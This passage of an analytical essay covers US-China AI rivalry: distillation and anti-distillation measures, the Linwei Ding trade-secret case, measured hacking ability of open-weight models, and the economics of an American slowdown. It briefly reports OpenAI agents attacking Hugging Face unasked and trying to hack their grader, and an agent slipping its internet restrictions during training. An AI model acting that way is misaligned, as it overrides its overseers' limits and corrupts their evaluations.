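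He may have had other motives. The Information reported that ByteDance wanted to avoid trouble with the White House. The ban was also less of a change than it sounds, because since 2023 the company had forbidden its staff to distil models whose weights are secret. But Zhang admitted that ByteDance was falling behind without distillation, so the decision did hurt the company, though it can withstand the setback because it earns plenty of money elsewhere.

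In July 2024, six months before DeepSeek released R1, the company's head, Liang Wenfeng, said that China would "forever be a follower" unless it closed the gap between originality and imitation. He was talking about Chinese technology in general.

AI Under Heaven cites a precedent from *Chip War*, Chris Miller's history of the semiconductor industry. A Soviet official handed engineers a smuggled American microchip and told them to copy it exactly. Miller argues that this policy kept the Soviet Union in second place because the country always depended on other people's inventions.

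In the Soviet bomb programme, by contrast, copying did not stop scientists from inventing. Six years after testing a copy of the American bomb, they tested a two-stage hydrogen bomb that they had worked out themselves. A copied bomb also stayed useful for years, while a copied chip was soon out of date. AI models are like chips in this respect, since companies replace them every few months.

DeepSeek's attention method shows that a company can follow the leader and still invent something the leader may want. The newsletter accepts this but objects that Chinese inventions mostly go into products that imitate American ones. One of its sources says DeepSeek would probably be working on self-driving cars if ChatGPT had not come out in 2022. But that is an example of learning from a rival's product what is possible, which a company can do without distilling anything. One reader replied that China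 has taken the same route in solar cells, following others first and then trying to overtake them. Chinese companies now make most of the world's solar cells, which supports his point.

Distillation holds a student model to its teacher's level only if the developer stops there. Training purely by imitation doesn't reward the student for outperforming its teacher, but the developer can then train it further by trial and error, particularly in programming, where a computer can test whether the code works. To go beyond the teacher's level, the follower has to pay for the same kind of experiments as the leader, and Chinese companies are short of the chips to run them.

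Copying can also get in the way of learning. A former ByteDance researcher said that some laboratories short of chips and good data had distilled Claude "just to be fast" instead of building independent systems. Pakistan did something similar when it dropped its own simple centrifuge for Khan's stolen design. A company may lose little by distilling if its researchers keep working on original problems, but if they spend their time collecting answers instead, it will find it harder to lead later, even if it gets more chips.

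### Making distillation harder

A company has to show its model's answers to paying customers, but it can try to keep distillers out and give them less to learn from. Anthropic and OpenAI now look for patterns of use that suggest distillation, and both hide their models' full reasoning. Anthropic also asks some customers it finds suspicious to prove their identity, and it has begun to charge for requests that its model refuses after detecting an attempt at distillation.

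The companies report that these measures have had large effects. Anthropic says that early evidence suggests distillers are collecting 90 to 99 per cent less data than before, and that the measures may cost it 5 to 7 per cent of its revenue. OpenAI says that its testers used to recover hidden reasoning in 54 per cent of attempts and now succeed in under 1 per cent. Nobody outside the companies has checked these figures, and Anthropic expects people to find ways around the new measures.

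Cutting the amount of data sharply may also reduce its usefulness much less. If Alibaba had had 99 per cent fewer than its 151 million exchanges, it would still have had about 1.5 million, nearly twice the number of examples DeepSeek used for its small models. The comparison is crude, because some of Alibaba's exchanges were probably never training examples, and matching a frontier model takes far more data than improving a small one.

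Hiding a model's reasoning gives less protection in programming, because the customer has to receive the finished code and can see many of the steps the model took to write it. According to ChinaTalk, programming is also where Chinese companies seem to have copied the most and come closest to American ones.

Distillers can also switch to another company's models. When Anthropic's safeguards spoiled Zhipu's attempt to copy Fable's hacking skills, Zhipu's staff turned to an older Claude model and to the leading model of another American company, which they thought were less well protected. The three American agencies therefore want companies to share what they know about suspicious accounts. They also recommend slightly altering the answers that suspected distillers receive, so an honest customer who is wrongly suspected could get worse answers.

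The Hindustan Times suggests that American companies may regret it if the measures work, because Chinese companies would then have to reach the frontier on their own. The Chinese companies would fall further behind at first, as ByteDance has, but they would have a stronger reason to develop what distillation had let them skip.

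## Stolen secrets and published weights: copying the model itself

A company that obtains the weights of a rival's model has the model itself, whereas distillation gives it only the model's answers. It can steal the weights, or download them if the developer publishes them, as many Chinese developers do. Models that anyone can download are called open-weight, and those whose developers keep the weights secret are called closed.

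### What comes with the weights

Anyone who has a model's weights can run it in private and train it further for a particular job, at a small fraction of what the original training cost. The newsletter article *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai has published GLM-5.3 Flash, a model with 320 billion weights, under a licence that lets anyone use and alter it. Stored at one byte per weight, which is common, the model would fit in the memory of one server with eight Nvidia H100 chips.

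Using such a model is also cheap. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had several models attack a simulated computer network, limiting each attempt to 100 million tokens (pieces of words). At the developers' advertised prices, a full attempt cost about $85 with two of Anthropic's Claude models, $46 with Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026).

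Someone who obtains the weights still needs chips to run many copies, and doesn't get the team and methods that will produce the next model. In the bakery example, the weights are like a machine that makes the rival's bread. Its owner still has to buy flour, and can't use the machine to invent next year's loaf.

A thief may get a newer model than a downloader, because companies often keep their best models in house for months. But a downloader often gets more help. DeepSeek published its training method along with R1, and users of open models share software and advice.

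### The files Linwei Ding took from Google

In one well-documented theft, Linwei Ding, a software engineer who joined Google in 2019, spent about a year from May 2022 copying confidential files about the data centres where the company trains its models. According to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, the files covered Google's own AI chips, its networking hardware and the software that makes thousands of chips work together as a supercomputer. Business Today's *Ex Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology* reports that prosecutors first counted more than 500 files and later more than 1,000.

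In 2023, while still at Google, Ding founded Zhisuan, a company in China that proposed to build systems for training large models. That November, he circulated a company document in which Zhisuan claimed experience with Google's platform of ten thousand chips and said "we just need to replicate and upgrade it", according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*.

A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, as Help Net Security's *Ex-Google engineer found guilty of stealing AI secrets* (2026) reported. In August the judge threw out the espionage counts, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). He ruled that prosecutors had not proved that Ding knew or intended, when he took the files, that he would benefit the Chinese government.

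On 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than twelve months in prison. The standard range was zero to six months, which the judge thought too light. Ding must also pay more than $189,000 in restitution and a $25,000 fine. Hess (2026) reports in *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft* that the United States imposed sanctions in October on five Chinese entities tied to him. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that he is appealing against his conviction.

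Ding took knowledge that a company can't get by distillation, so the files might have saved time for a large company with plenty of chips. But Zhisuan was a start-up, and accounts of the trial describe its plans and Ding's meetings with investors, but no working supercomputer. To use the files fully, it would have needed thousands of advanced chips or a factory able to make Google's designs. On the evidence the judge accepted, Ding looks more like an employee who wanted to start a business with his employer's secrets than like Klaus Fuchs, who meant to help a government.

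### How well companies guard their weights

Thefts of weights have left less of a public record. The best-known loss was a leak in early 2023, when somebody posted the weights of Meta's LLaMA model online within about a week of Meta sharing the model with approved researchers. Outsiders can't tell how many other models have been stolen or leaked, since a company may not notice a theft or may keep quiet about it, and the thief can run the model in private.

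In 2024 RAND, an American research organisation, proposed five levels of security for weights, based on whom the defences should be able to stop:

1. Amateurs.
2. Professional hackers making an opportunistic attempt.
3. Criminal gangs and disloyal employees.
4. Routine operations by the most capable states.
5. The same states' top-priority operations.

RAND thought a company would probably need its government's help to reach the fifth level. Companies publish too little for outsiders to place them exactly on this scale. When Anthropic tightened its security in May 2025, it did not claim it could stop the most sophisticated state hackers or insiders, which suggests roughly level 3. Ding was a threat of the third kind, an employee whom Google had given access to confidential information.

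### Why nobody can recall a published model

If a company finds that customers are misusing a closed model, it can block their accounts, improve its filters or withdraw the model. It loses all these options when it publishes the weights. AISI points out that people can copy the file, pass it on, remove its safeguards and run it on private systems that nobody monitors. CAISI, the American government's evaluation centre, notes that users who run an open-weight model themselves can get round its safeguards, however strong they are.

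A developer that regrets releasing a model's weights can only stop publishing new models. Until the released model becomes obsolete, a government with no AI researchers of its own can use it as freely as the company that trained it, as far as its chips allow.

### How quickly open models caught up in hacking

Hacking is a good test of how fast a dangerous ability spreads this way, because several groups have measured it repeatedly. AISI tests models on individual tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, and on whole attacks against simulated networks called ranges. One range has about 20 computers, and the full attack on it takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours.

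In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete this range. Anthropic had released it only to selected organisations that protect important software. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. So two American companies had models that could do this before any open-weight model could.

AISI's July estimate that the leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind in hacking is based mainly on GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June. GLM-5.2 did about as well on 70 separate tasks as the best American models from February, but on the 32-step range it got only as far as a Claude model from November 2025. DeepSeek V4 Pro was about five months behind on the separate tasks. On the range, it did worse than a Claude model released seven months before it, which had not been at the frontier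 in hacking, so DeepSeek's lag in carrying out whole attacks was probably longer than seven months.

The estimate also compared GLM-5.2 with American models from before the large jump in April. GLM-5.2 reached only step 11 of the range on average, so it was still unknown how long an open-weight model would take to match Mythos Preview. AISI warned that its result did not predict this.

The estimate did not cover Kimi K3, which Moonshot released on 16 July with the weights to follow. When AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3, it finished the range in one of ten attempts, about three months after Mythos Preview had done so, but it was much less reliable. According to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), it reached step 17 on average, while the best American models averaged 28.5 and the two most reliable finished six and seven times out of ten. The institutes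 also tested it on 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. The best American models gained the highest level of control in 20 cases on average, and Kimi K3 in none.

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 did so much better on general tests than at hacking. Anthropic blocks advanced requests for help with hacking, so anyone who trained a model on Claude's answers would have few examples of that skill to copy. If so, a company can slow the spread of one dangerous skill while others spread freely. But nobody has shown that this explains the gap, and the blocking did not hold back every Chinese company for long.

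Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, announced GLM-5.3 in August. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic study, reports that the model can build complete exploits, programs that use a software flaw to attack a system, without human help. It succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts on the Chrome flaws, and Mythos Preview in 56, according to *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026). In Anthropic's test, an open-weight model had nearly matched Mythos Preview on this skill within about five months. Anthropic also says that Z.ai had tried to copy hacking skills from Claude, so some of the company's progress may have come from distillation.

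By then the leading American companies had better models. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 per cent on the Chrome flaws, compared with 78 per cent for Anthropic's newer Mythos 5. These scores include credit for partial progress, so they are much higher than the share of complete exploits. The security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 simulated attacks at least once, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a separate, slightly different assessment.

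CAISI estimated that GLM-5.3 was about four months behind. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used Epoch AI's index of hacking ability and found a longer lag.

| Source | Open-weight models tested | Lag in hacking |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, internal tests | Released January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI, separate tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, 32-step range | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
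| CAISI, reported by The Straits Times | GLM-5.3 | About 4 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

The 2026 estimates of the lag are all between four and seven months, but the tests differ too much to show whether it shrank between GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3. AISI's figures suggest that a model can match the frontier on separate skills before it can combine them in a long attack.

In December AISI reported results from a harder range, which simulates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the research systems in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. A typical run with the newest model took about 15 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September. If open-weight models lag by four to seven months,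 one would do the same between January and April 2027.

That date is a rough projection, and the test was easier than a real attack in important ways. The network was small and had no human defenders, and a mistake in its setup gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. AISI also switched off the models' safeguards, and someone with a copy of an open-weight model could do this permanently. AI developers probably have better defences than the simulated company. Still, models that can break into research networks could eventually help people steal the weights of more capable models.

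### The dispute over open release

Supporters of open release point out that it gives many more people the means to defend themselves. A hospital or a small government can run an open-weight model without sending private data to an American or Chinese company, and can adapt it to its own systems. The permanence that makes a dangerous release so hard to correct is also useful to honest users, because the supplier can't change or withdraw a model they depend on.

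Z.ai says it has recorded 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source projects, some of them in the widely used Linux operating system. The company wanted to show that its model helps defenders, and the count doesn't show how many flaws were serious or how many have been fixed. Hugging Face also used open-weight models to defend itself when OpenAI's agents attacked it in July 2026, The Decoder reports.

Publishing a model's weights also lets outsiders study it without the developer's permission. AISI notes that some safety research requires access to the weights. This benefit is greatest for research on how a model works inside, because people can also find dangerous behaviour by testing a model through its developer's website.

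Critics reply that defenders can get much of the benefit without giving attackers the same tool. Anthropic's restricted release let selected defenders use Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software. Defenders outside that group had to wait, and some may never have qualified. Anthropic also competes with Z.ai and earns its money from closed models, so it has a commercial reason to favour restricted access.

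A developer can combine the two approaches for a time. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai delayed publishing GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks for safety testing and let vetted security companies evaluate the model first. Two weeks may be enough to find out what a model can do, but organisations often need months to repair their software. Defenders had already had four or five months since Mythos Preview, so Z.ai's delay added little.

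The balance also depends on which skill the model has. Once an organisation fixes a flaw in its software, the same exploit stops working there, so a few months' warning can permanently reduce the harm. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) names biological capabilities as another risk of removing safeguards, and a software update can't protect people against a new disease. The case for withholding weights is therefore stronger for a model that could give serious help with biological weapons, though developers would have to judge whether it could before release, using tests that can't safely include the whole task.

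### Weights and bomb blueprints

Libya bought equipment and was promised a complete weapons plant, but it got nothing usable because it lacked the people and industry to make the technology work. Someone who obtains a model's weights needs much less, because the developer's skill is already built into them, just as a technician's skill was built into the PCR machine.

The model can also carry out much of a hacking attack itself, whereas in a biology laboratory it can only advise someone who does the work by hand. But UK AISI and CAISI judged that Kimi K3 could attack only small, weakly defended networks on its own, and only after someone had given it access. A government that wanted to attack a well-defended target would probably still need skilled people.

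Ding's files were more like the centrifuge drawings that Khan sold, because a buyer needed chips and engineers to make much use of them. Governments also have fewer ways to stop weights from spreading. Britain and the United States could follow Khan's parts to a ship and have it stopped, but governments have no single shipment to seize once thousands of people have downloaded a model.

A country that relies on downloaded weights is still dependent on its supplier, as Libya would have been. If Chinese companies stopped publishing their models, the country could keep using and adapting the ones it had, but these would become less useful for hacking as other countries fixed the security flaws in their software.

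## A slowdown by the United States alone

In his September 2026 essay, Amodei argued that the United States and its allies could slow AI development by no more than their lead over China. He is right if Chinese companies would keep their present speed whatever American companies did. But some of that speed comes from following American companies, so an American slowdown might slow Chinese companies too.

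### Amodei's two essays

Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. The first, he wrote, was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because AI systems were helping to build their successors, a process researchers call recursive self-improvement. The second was the attack on Hugging Face in July, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets without being asked to and tried to hack the program grading them. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the whole internet through a network of hijacked computers.

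He thought calls for a pause in 2023 had made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn how a dangerous one might behave. Researchers could learn a great deal about this from the models of 2026. He believed an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of ability would greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time well.

A year or two exceeds Amodei's own limit. In a second essay, published on 30 November, he wrote that American companies were rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). He hopes to gain more time by widening the lead and, eventually, by reaching some agreement with China. To widen the lead, he supports limits on selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China and better protection against theft and distillation,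 according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

The second essay proposes rules for American law. One might require a company to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop a better one, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Amodei still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build it first.

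Some critics wanted Amodei to go further. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, called for a ban on AI too powerful for humans to control. The blogger thezvi argued in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the American lead was larger than Amodei acknowledged, especially if the worry was that China would go on to push the frontier much further. The blogger also wanted Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if every relevant party joined.

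### Objections in Washington and Beijing

David Sacks, formerly President Trump's adviser on AI, made the usual objection most directly when he said that the United States was "only six to nine months ahead of China. So really, every month counts" (quoted by 80,000 Hours). Trump also opposed a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins" (Kumari, 2026, *AI slow down*), and called warnings about safety a "sick conspiracy" (Mint, *‘Trump, Xi Too Consumed To Save The World From AI’*).

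The Chinese newspaper Global Times also objected, describing Amodei's proposal as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve an American monopoly, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Amodei wants American companies to slow down, which worried Trump, and he wants barriers that would keep Chinese companies behind in the meantime, which the newspaper was attacking.

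Sacks is right that a slowdown would set the United States back, but how far depends on what the government asks for. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that the safety rules under discussion would use up only 1 or 2 per cent of American computing power, against a tenfold American advantage. The Institute for Progress (IFP) estimate implies that each doubling of computing power adds 3.25 months to the lead, so losing 2 per cent would shorten it by about three days. A six-month halt is a far larger demand, so Sacks's objection deserves more weight there.

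### The companies' own pauses in 2026

American companies have already paused some of their work. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) reports that for two weeks in the summer the company stopped part of the trial-and-error training that prepares its latest models for release, and that it held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic stopped outside tests of its models' hacking skills and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks, according to its August post *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

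In September an OpenAI agent got round restrictions on its internet access during training. OpenAI then said it would pause all other training, testing and running of its most capable models that involved tool use, the Press Trust of India reported. By December AISI had tested a newer OpenAI model, GPT-6.2 Astra.

In Amodei's second essay, Anthropic announced a longer delay, Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. The company put off its next model's pretraining (the long first stage, in which a model learns from a vast body of data) by at least six weeks, from November to January. It wanted time to improve the model's alignment (how reliably it does what its developers intend) and better protect its weights. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), the company moved dozens of engineers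 from improving its models' abilities to safety and security, and was moving more than 100 other employees. It said it would extend the delay if security had not improved enough by January.

None of these pauses can show how China would respond to an American slowdown. They lasted only weeks, and estimates of the American lead differ by months, so a change that small would be hard to detect. Each company stopped only some of its work, and Anthropic carried on with smaller experiments. The companies also paused at different times, so Chinese developers could always learn from another American company's models.

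Even a clear change in Chinese progress would be hard to interpret. During the same months, American companies made distillation harder, and in November the American government restricted the renting of chips abroad. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that Zhipu then delayed its releases because it had less access to advanced chips. A researcher who looked only at release dates might mistake the effect of the chip rules for the effect of a laboratory's pause.

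### Limits on computing power and research methods

ChinaTalk argues that China would not carry on at the same speed if the United States slowed down, and concludes that the United States could regulate AI without necessarily needing an agreement with China. It considers two policies. The first would limit what developers may use to make better models, such as computing power or AI systems that automate research. ChinaTalk expects that the United States would then lose a good part of its lead, but probably not all of it.

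Giving up computing power could shorten the American lead by less than it seems, because the expected lead depends on doublings of computing power. If the leading American companies gave up half their computing power, their 16-fold advantage would shrink by one doubling, to eightfold, and the expected lead would fall from about 13 months to a little under ten. If Chinese companies still gained 6.5 months by copying, the actual lead would fall from about six and a half months to about three.

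On the same assumptions, giving up three-quarters of American computing power would eliminate the lead. But Chinese companies would probably gain less from copying as they got closer, because a company has less to learn from a model only slightly better than its own. The estimate also covers only cuts in computing power. A ban on using AI to automate research might slow American progress much more if AI already does a large share of the work, and nobody can reliably estimate that loss in months.

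ChinaTalk accepts that American companies would also lose money, but points out that the lost sales would not necessarily go to Chinese companies. 80,000 Hours reports that the six leading Chinese AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do. A customer who could not buy a better American model might keep using the old one. The lost revenue would still matter if American companies needed it for chips, since their advantage in chips is the main reason for their lead.

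### Longer delays before release

Under the second policy, companies keep building models but test them for longer before releasing them to the public. Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, said that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could keep new abilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

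ChinaTalk supposes that Chinese companies gain about six months of progress by following American ones. If American companies held each model back for an extra six months, Chinese companies would lose roughly six months of new models to learn from. The gap between the best models on each side might therefore change very little, and ChinaTalk thinks the real American lead could even grow.

Outsiders might think the American lead was shrinking when it was growing. Suppose the United States leads China by seven months in released models and by nine months in the best models each side has built. If American companies delayed releases by six months, and this slowed Chinese companies by three, the public lead would shrink from seven months to four, while the real lead would grow from nine months to twelve. Newspapers would report that China was catching up, and politicians might end the policy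 while it was widening the real lead.

Release delays also do little about the danger that persuaded Amodei to call for a slowdown. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, before any customer was involved. A delay gives a company time to find a model's faults before the public depends on it, but the company can meanwhile use the model to build a more dangerous one. Amodei's proposal of 60 to 90 days would limit this internal use, so it is closer to ChinaTalk's first policy.

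### The arithmetic of a six-month halt

A worked example shows how much depends on copying. The figures are only illustrative. Suppose that Chinese companies would be 13.5 months behind because of their shortage of computing power, and that copying saves them 6.5 months. The actual gap is then seven months. Now suppose that every American company halts development for six months:

gap after the halt = gap without copying − months halted − months still gained by copying

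If Chinese companies keep everything they gain by copying and continue at their old speed, the gap shrinks to 13.5 − 6 − 6.5 = 1 month, which almost eliminates the American lead, as Amodei would expect. If they gain nothing by copying, because there are no new American models to learn from, the gap is 13.5 − 6 = 7.5 months.

The second answer can't be quite right, because it makes the gap wider than it was before the halt. Chinese companies would not forget what they had already learned, so the gap would be seven months at most. For it to stay that wide, they would have to spend the halt working out for themselves what copying had let them skip, without improving their best models at all. That seems unlikely for companies as inventive as DeepSeek.

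A more realistic assumption is that losing American models would slow Chinese companies without stopping them. If progress is measured in months at the old American pace, the time they would need to draw level during a halt is:

months to draw level = gap in months ÷ Chinese speed as a share of the old American pace

| Effect of an American halt on Chinese companies | Gap after six months | Time until they draw level |
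|---|---|---|
| They continue at the old pace | 1 month | 7 months |
| They slow to 60 per cent of the old pace | About 3.5 months | Nearly 12 months |
| They make no gain until their own research catches up, then continue at the old pace | 7 months | 13.5 months |

The 60 per cent figure is invented for the example. Under all three assumptions the United States would still be ahead after a six-month halt, but under the first its lead would be only a month, and estimates of the gap are not precise to within a month.

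American companies could also slow down instead of stopping. Suppose Chinese companies, working entirely alone, could manage 60 per cent of the present American pace. American companies could then slow to that pace without falling behind. Their lead might shrink, since Chinese companies would continue to copy, but copying can only bring a follower level with the leader. The follower would have to move faster than the leader through its own research to get ahead.

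Amodei's proposed waiting period might slow American companies by about this much. If a company takes four months to develop each generation of models, and must then wait two or three months before using it to develop the next, it will work at between 57 and 67 per cent of its former speed. The loss would be smaller if the company could do other useful work while it waited.

The best evidence of how fast Chinese companies would progress on their own is indirect. ByteDance has fallen behind without distillation, but its rivals may have pulled ahead partly because they kept copying. Its experience therefore doesn't show how fast the whole industry would move if nobody had new American models to copy. Graham Webster, a Stanford specialist in Chinese technology policy, warns against assuming that everything depends on distillation. In Transpacifica's *What if the US and China both have 'leads'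 in AI?*, he says there is "real innovation going on".

IFP's estimate could also mean that without copying, Chinese companies would be further behind but no slower. If the ratio of American to Chinese computing power stayed the same and both sides kept working normally, China would then follow 13 months behind at the same speed. American companies could give up about a year of progress without losing the lead, which is more than Amodei's limit suggests, but they could not slow down indefinitely. Whether copying only shortens Chinese companies' lag or makes them permanently faster therefore matters for a long slowdown, and the available evidence is not enough to tell which.

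### What could let China catch up sooner

After an American halt, Chinese companies would still have answers from American models to train on. They have already collected many millions, and existing American models would probably stay on sale. ChinaTalk describes a grey market in China where resellers provide access to Claude through foreign proxies, and some sell customers' questions and answers as training data. Hiding a model's reasoning may not fully protect it from copying. ChinaTalk cites research in which a model learned to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary, and other models improved greatly when trained on the reconstructed reasoning.

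Because of this stock of answers, the benefit of copying would fade over several months, so the United States would probably lose the most in the first months of a halt. The answers would help Chinese companies approach the best existing American model, but they would have to surpass it without a better model to learn from.

A shortage of chips would restrain Chinese companies for longer, but perhaps not for the whole of a slowdown lasting many years. A speaker quoted in *Gwern on creating your own AI race and China's fast follower* described a "quiet confidence" in China about its national plans for chips and data centres, even if it had to wait some years for the most advanced chipmaking machines. Chinese AI executives sounded less confident in January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now*. Justin Lin, who led Alibaba's work on its Qwen models,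 put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking OpenAI or Anthropic within three to five years at less than 20 per cent. Yao Shunyu of Tencent thought China could realistically catch up in that time, but called the lack of advanced chipmaking machines the main technical obstacle.

Both men presumably assumed that American companies would keep going. Still, chip factories take years to build, so a six-month halt would end before new ones could make much difference. American companies could also keep buying chips during a halt. Over a five-year slowdown, China might double its computing power relative to the United States, which would shorten the expected lead by about 3.25 months. Removing the American advantage completely would take four such doublings.

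AI that speeds up AI research could change these calculations more than chips could. At present it probably favours the United States, which has better models and more chips to run them on, so a slowdown would give up an advantage that was starting to grow. Amodei wants to slow this process in particular. The 60 per cent figure also depends on the follower's speed staying the same. If Chinese companies reached a level at which their own models did most of the research while American companies waited just below it, they could speed up and pass the American companies, even with fewer chips.

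A slowdown would therefore be riskiest for the United States if American companies stopped just short of that level while China was only a few months behind. If they stopped earlier, Chinese companies would have more work to do before reaching it. The United States would have the stronger AI researchers if its companies stopped after passing that level, but by then it might have created the dangers it was trying to avoid. Nobody can place that level precisely, and developers may recognise it only after they have passed it.

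It is difficult to know whether a slowdown is happening, because American companies and China could both hide models. An American company could announce a halt but continue training in secret, which would keep its lead but do nothing for safety. Amodei wants outside evaluators inside the companies, with access like an employee's, to check for this. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised such access, but thezvi writes that they are not providing all of it, partly because they want to protect their trade secrets.

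A rival can't distil a hidden model, so it would have to steal the weights to copy it. Anthropic has moved the training of its sensitive models to isolated computers, which should make theft harder. But news of what a hidden model can do may still help a rival, as the announcement of o1 seems to have helped DeepSeek.

### Overhang and people who leave

Developers can also build up resources and ideas during a pause and use them afterwards. AI researchers call this an overhang. If a rule bans only the training of large models, companies can keep buying chips, collecting data and testing ideas on small models. When the rule ends, they can train a much larger model with better methods, and abilities that would have appeared gradually may arrive together. Similarly, the nuclear test moratorium of 1958 to 1961 probably delayed new warheads by less than it delayed testing. According to UA.News,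 Anthropic expects its smaller experiments to make up for some, but far from all, of its six-week delay.

An overhang weakens both the case for a pause and the objection to it. Suppose American companies recover two of the six months they lost. The pause then delays dangerous abilities by only four months. But in the worst case in the table, in which Chinese companies continue at their old pace, the American lead is about three months instead of one. Developers who count on the recovery to protect their lead can't also claim that the pause delays dangerous abilities by the full six months.

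The sudden jump after a pause may be more dangerous than steady progress, because safety researchers would have fewer intermediate models to learn from. Limiting small experiments too would reduce the overhang, but such a rule would be harder to enforce and would interfere with safety research. Companies could use the pause for safety work, as Anthropic says it is doing, so that they know more when large-scale training resumes. The pause would then be worthwhile if safety improved more than abilities did.

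Some researchers might leave the country rather than wait, taking their know-how with them. Qian doubts that this would matter much during a slowdown, and people who moved to China to do more research would often be disappointed, because chips are scarce there. Researchers would also be more likely to leave during a long halt than during a six-week delay. A company can keep many of them by giving them other work, as Anthropic has done by moving its engineers to safety work.

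### How large a lead would be enough?

Amodei's limit is hard to apply because estimates of the lead change quickly. Before July 2026 American politicians and companies took comfort in estimates that China was 6 to 12 months behind. Then Moonshot released Kimi K3. The next day, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that the model had beaten the best American ones in a popular test of programming skill. In November Tom's Hardware wrote that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind.

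In between, Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, estimated that open-weight models, many of the best of them Chinese, were 4.4 months behind closed ones. According to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, Mozilla also found that open models were improving faster, with the length of task they could handle doubling every 3.9 months, compared with every 5.5 months for closed models. Mozilla promotes open models, and it made the estimate by fitting curves to limited data. But if followers really were improving that much faster, the lead would shrink even without a slowdown, so part of any lead lost during a slowdown would have been lost anyway.

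A government that followed the headlines would have concluded in July that it could not slow down at all, and in November that it could slow down for nine months. It would do better to choose a lead that covers the planned slowdown at the follower's likely speed, and then add a margin for mistakes:

lead needed = months halted × follower's speed + margin for error

If the United States halted for six months and Chinese companies continued at 60 per cent of the old American pace, it would need a lead of about three and a half months to avoid falling behind, with no margin for error. If Chinese companies did not slow down at all, it would need six months. A cautious government would use the higher figure and add at least two or three months, since estimates of the lead often differ by that much. The total of eight or nine months is at the top of most current estimates of the American lead.

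Qian doubts that any such number would satisfy people in Washington. Several people there told Qian that stricter controls on exports and distillation would make the United States more comfortable slowing down, but Qian argues that their implicit view of the lead it needs is "the larger, the better". When tests show that China is months behind, people point to its other advantages, such as its electricity, engineers or popular open-weight models, and fear that a slowdown would make them decisive.

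Some of these comparisons are legitimate. Webster notes that a customer who wants to run a capable model on private computers without anyone's permission may find that only a Chinese model is suitable. China is ahead for that customer, even if American models do better on most tests. But this kind of lead is weak evidence of who will build the most powerful model next, and Qian thinks people in Washington often confuse the two kinds of lead.

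Qian explains why a slowdown is politically difficult but does not show that a larger lead is useless. A one-year lead would leave more room for mistakes than a six-month lead, and a government can reasonably want that room before it takes a risk it may not be able to undo. If it names the lead it wants in advance, it can at least tell when it has got there. Qian warns that without such a number, "get ahead first" can remain an argument against a slowdown for ever. The United States could get further ahead by letting AI speed up AI development, but that is what Amodei most wants to slow.

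## A pause by agreement: limits on chips, research and breakout

If the United States and China agreed to pause together, the American lead would no longer limit how long the pause could last. But each country would need a way to check that the other had stopped.

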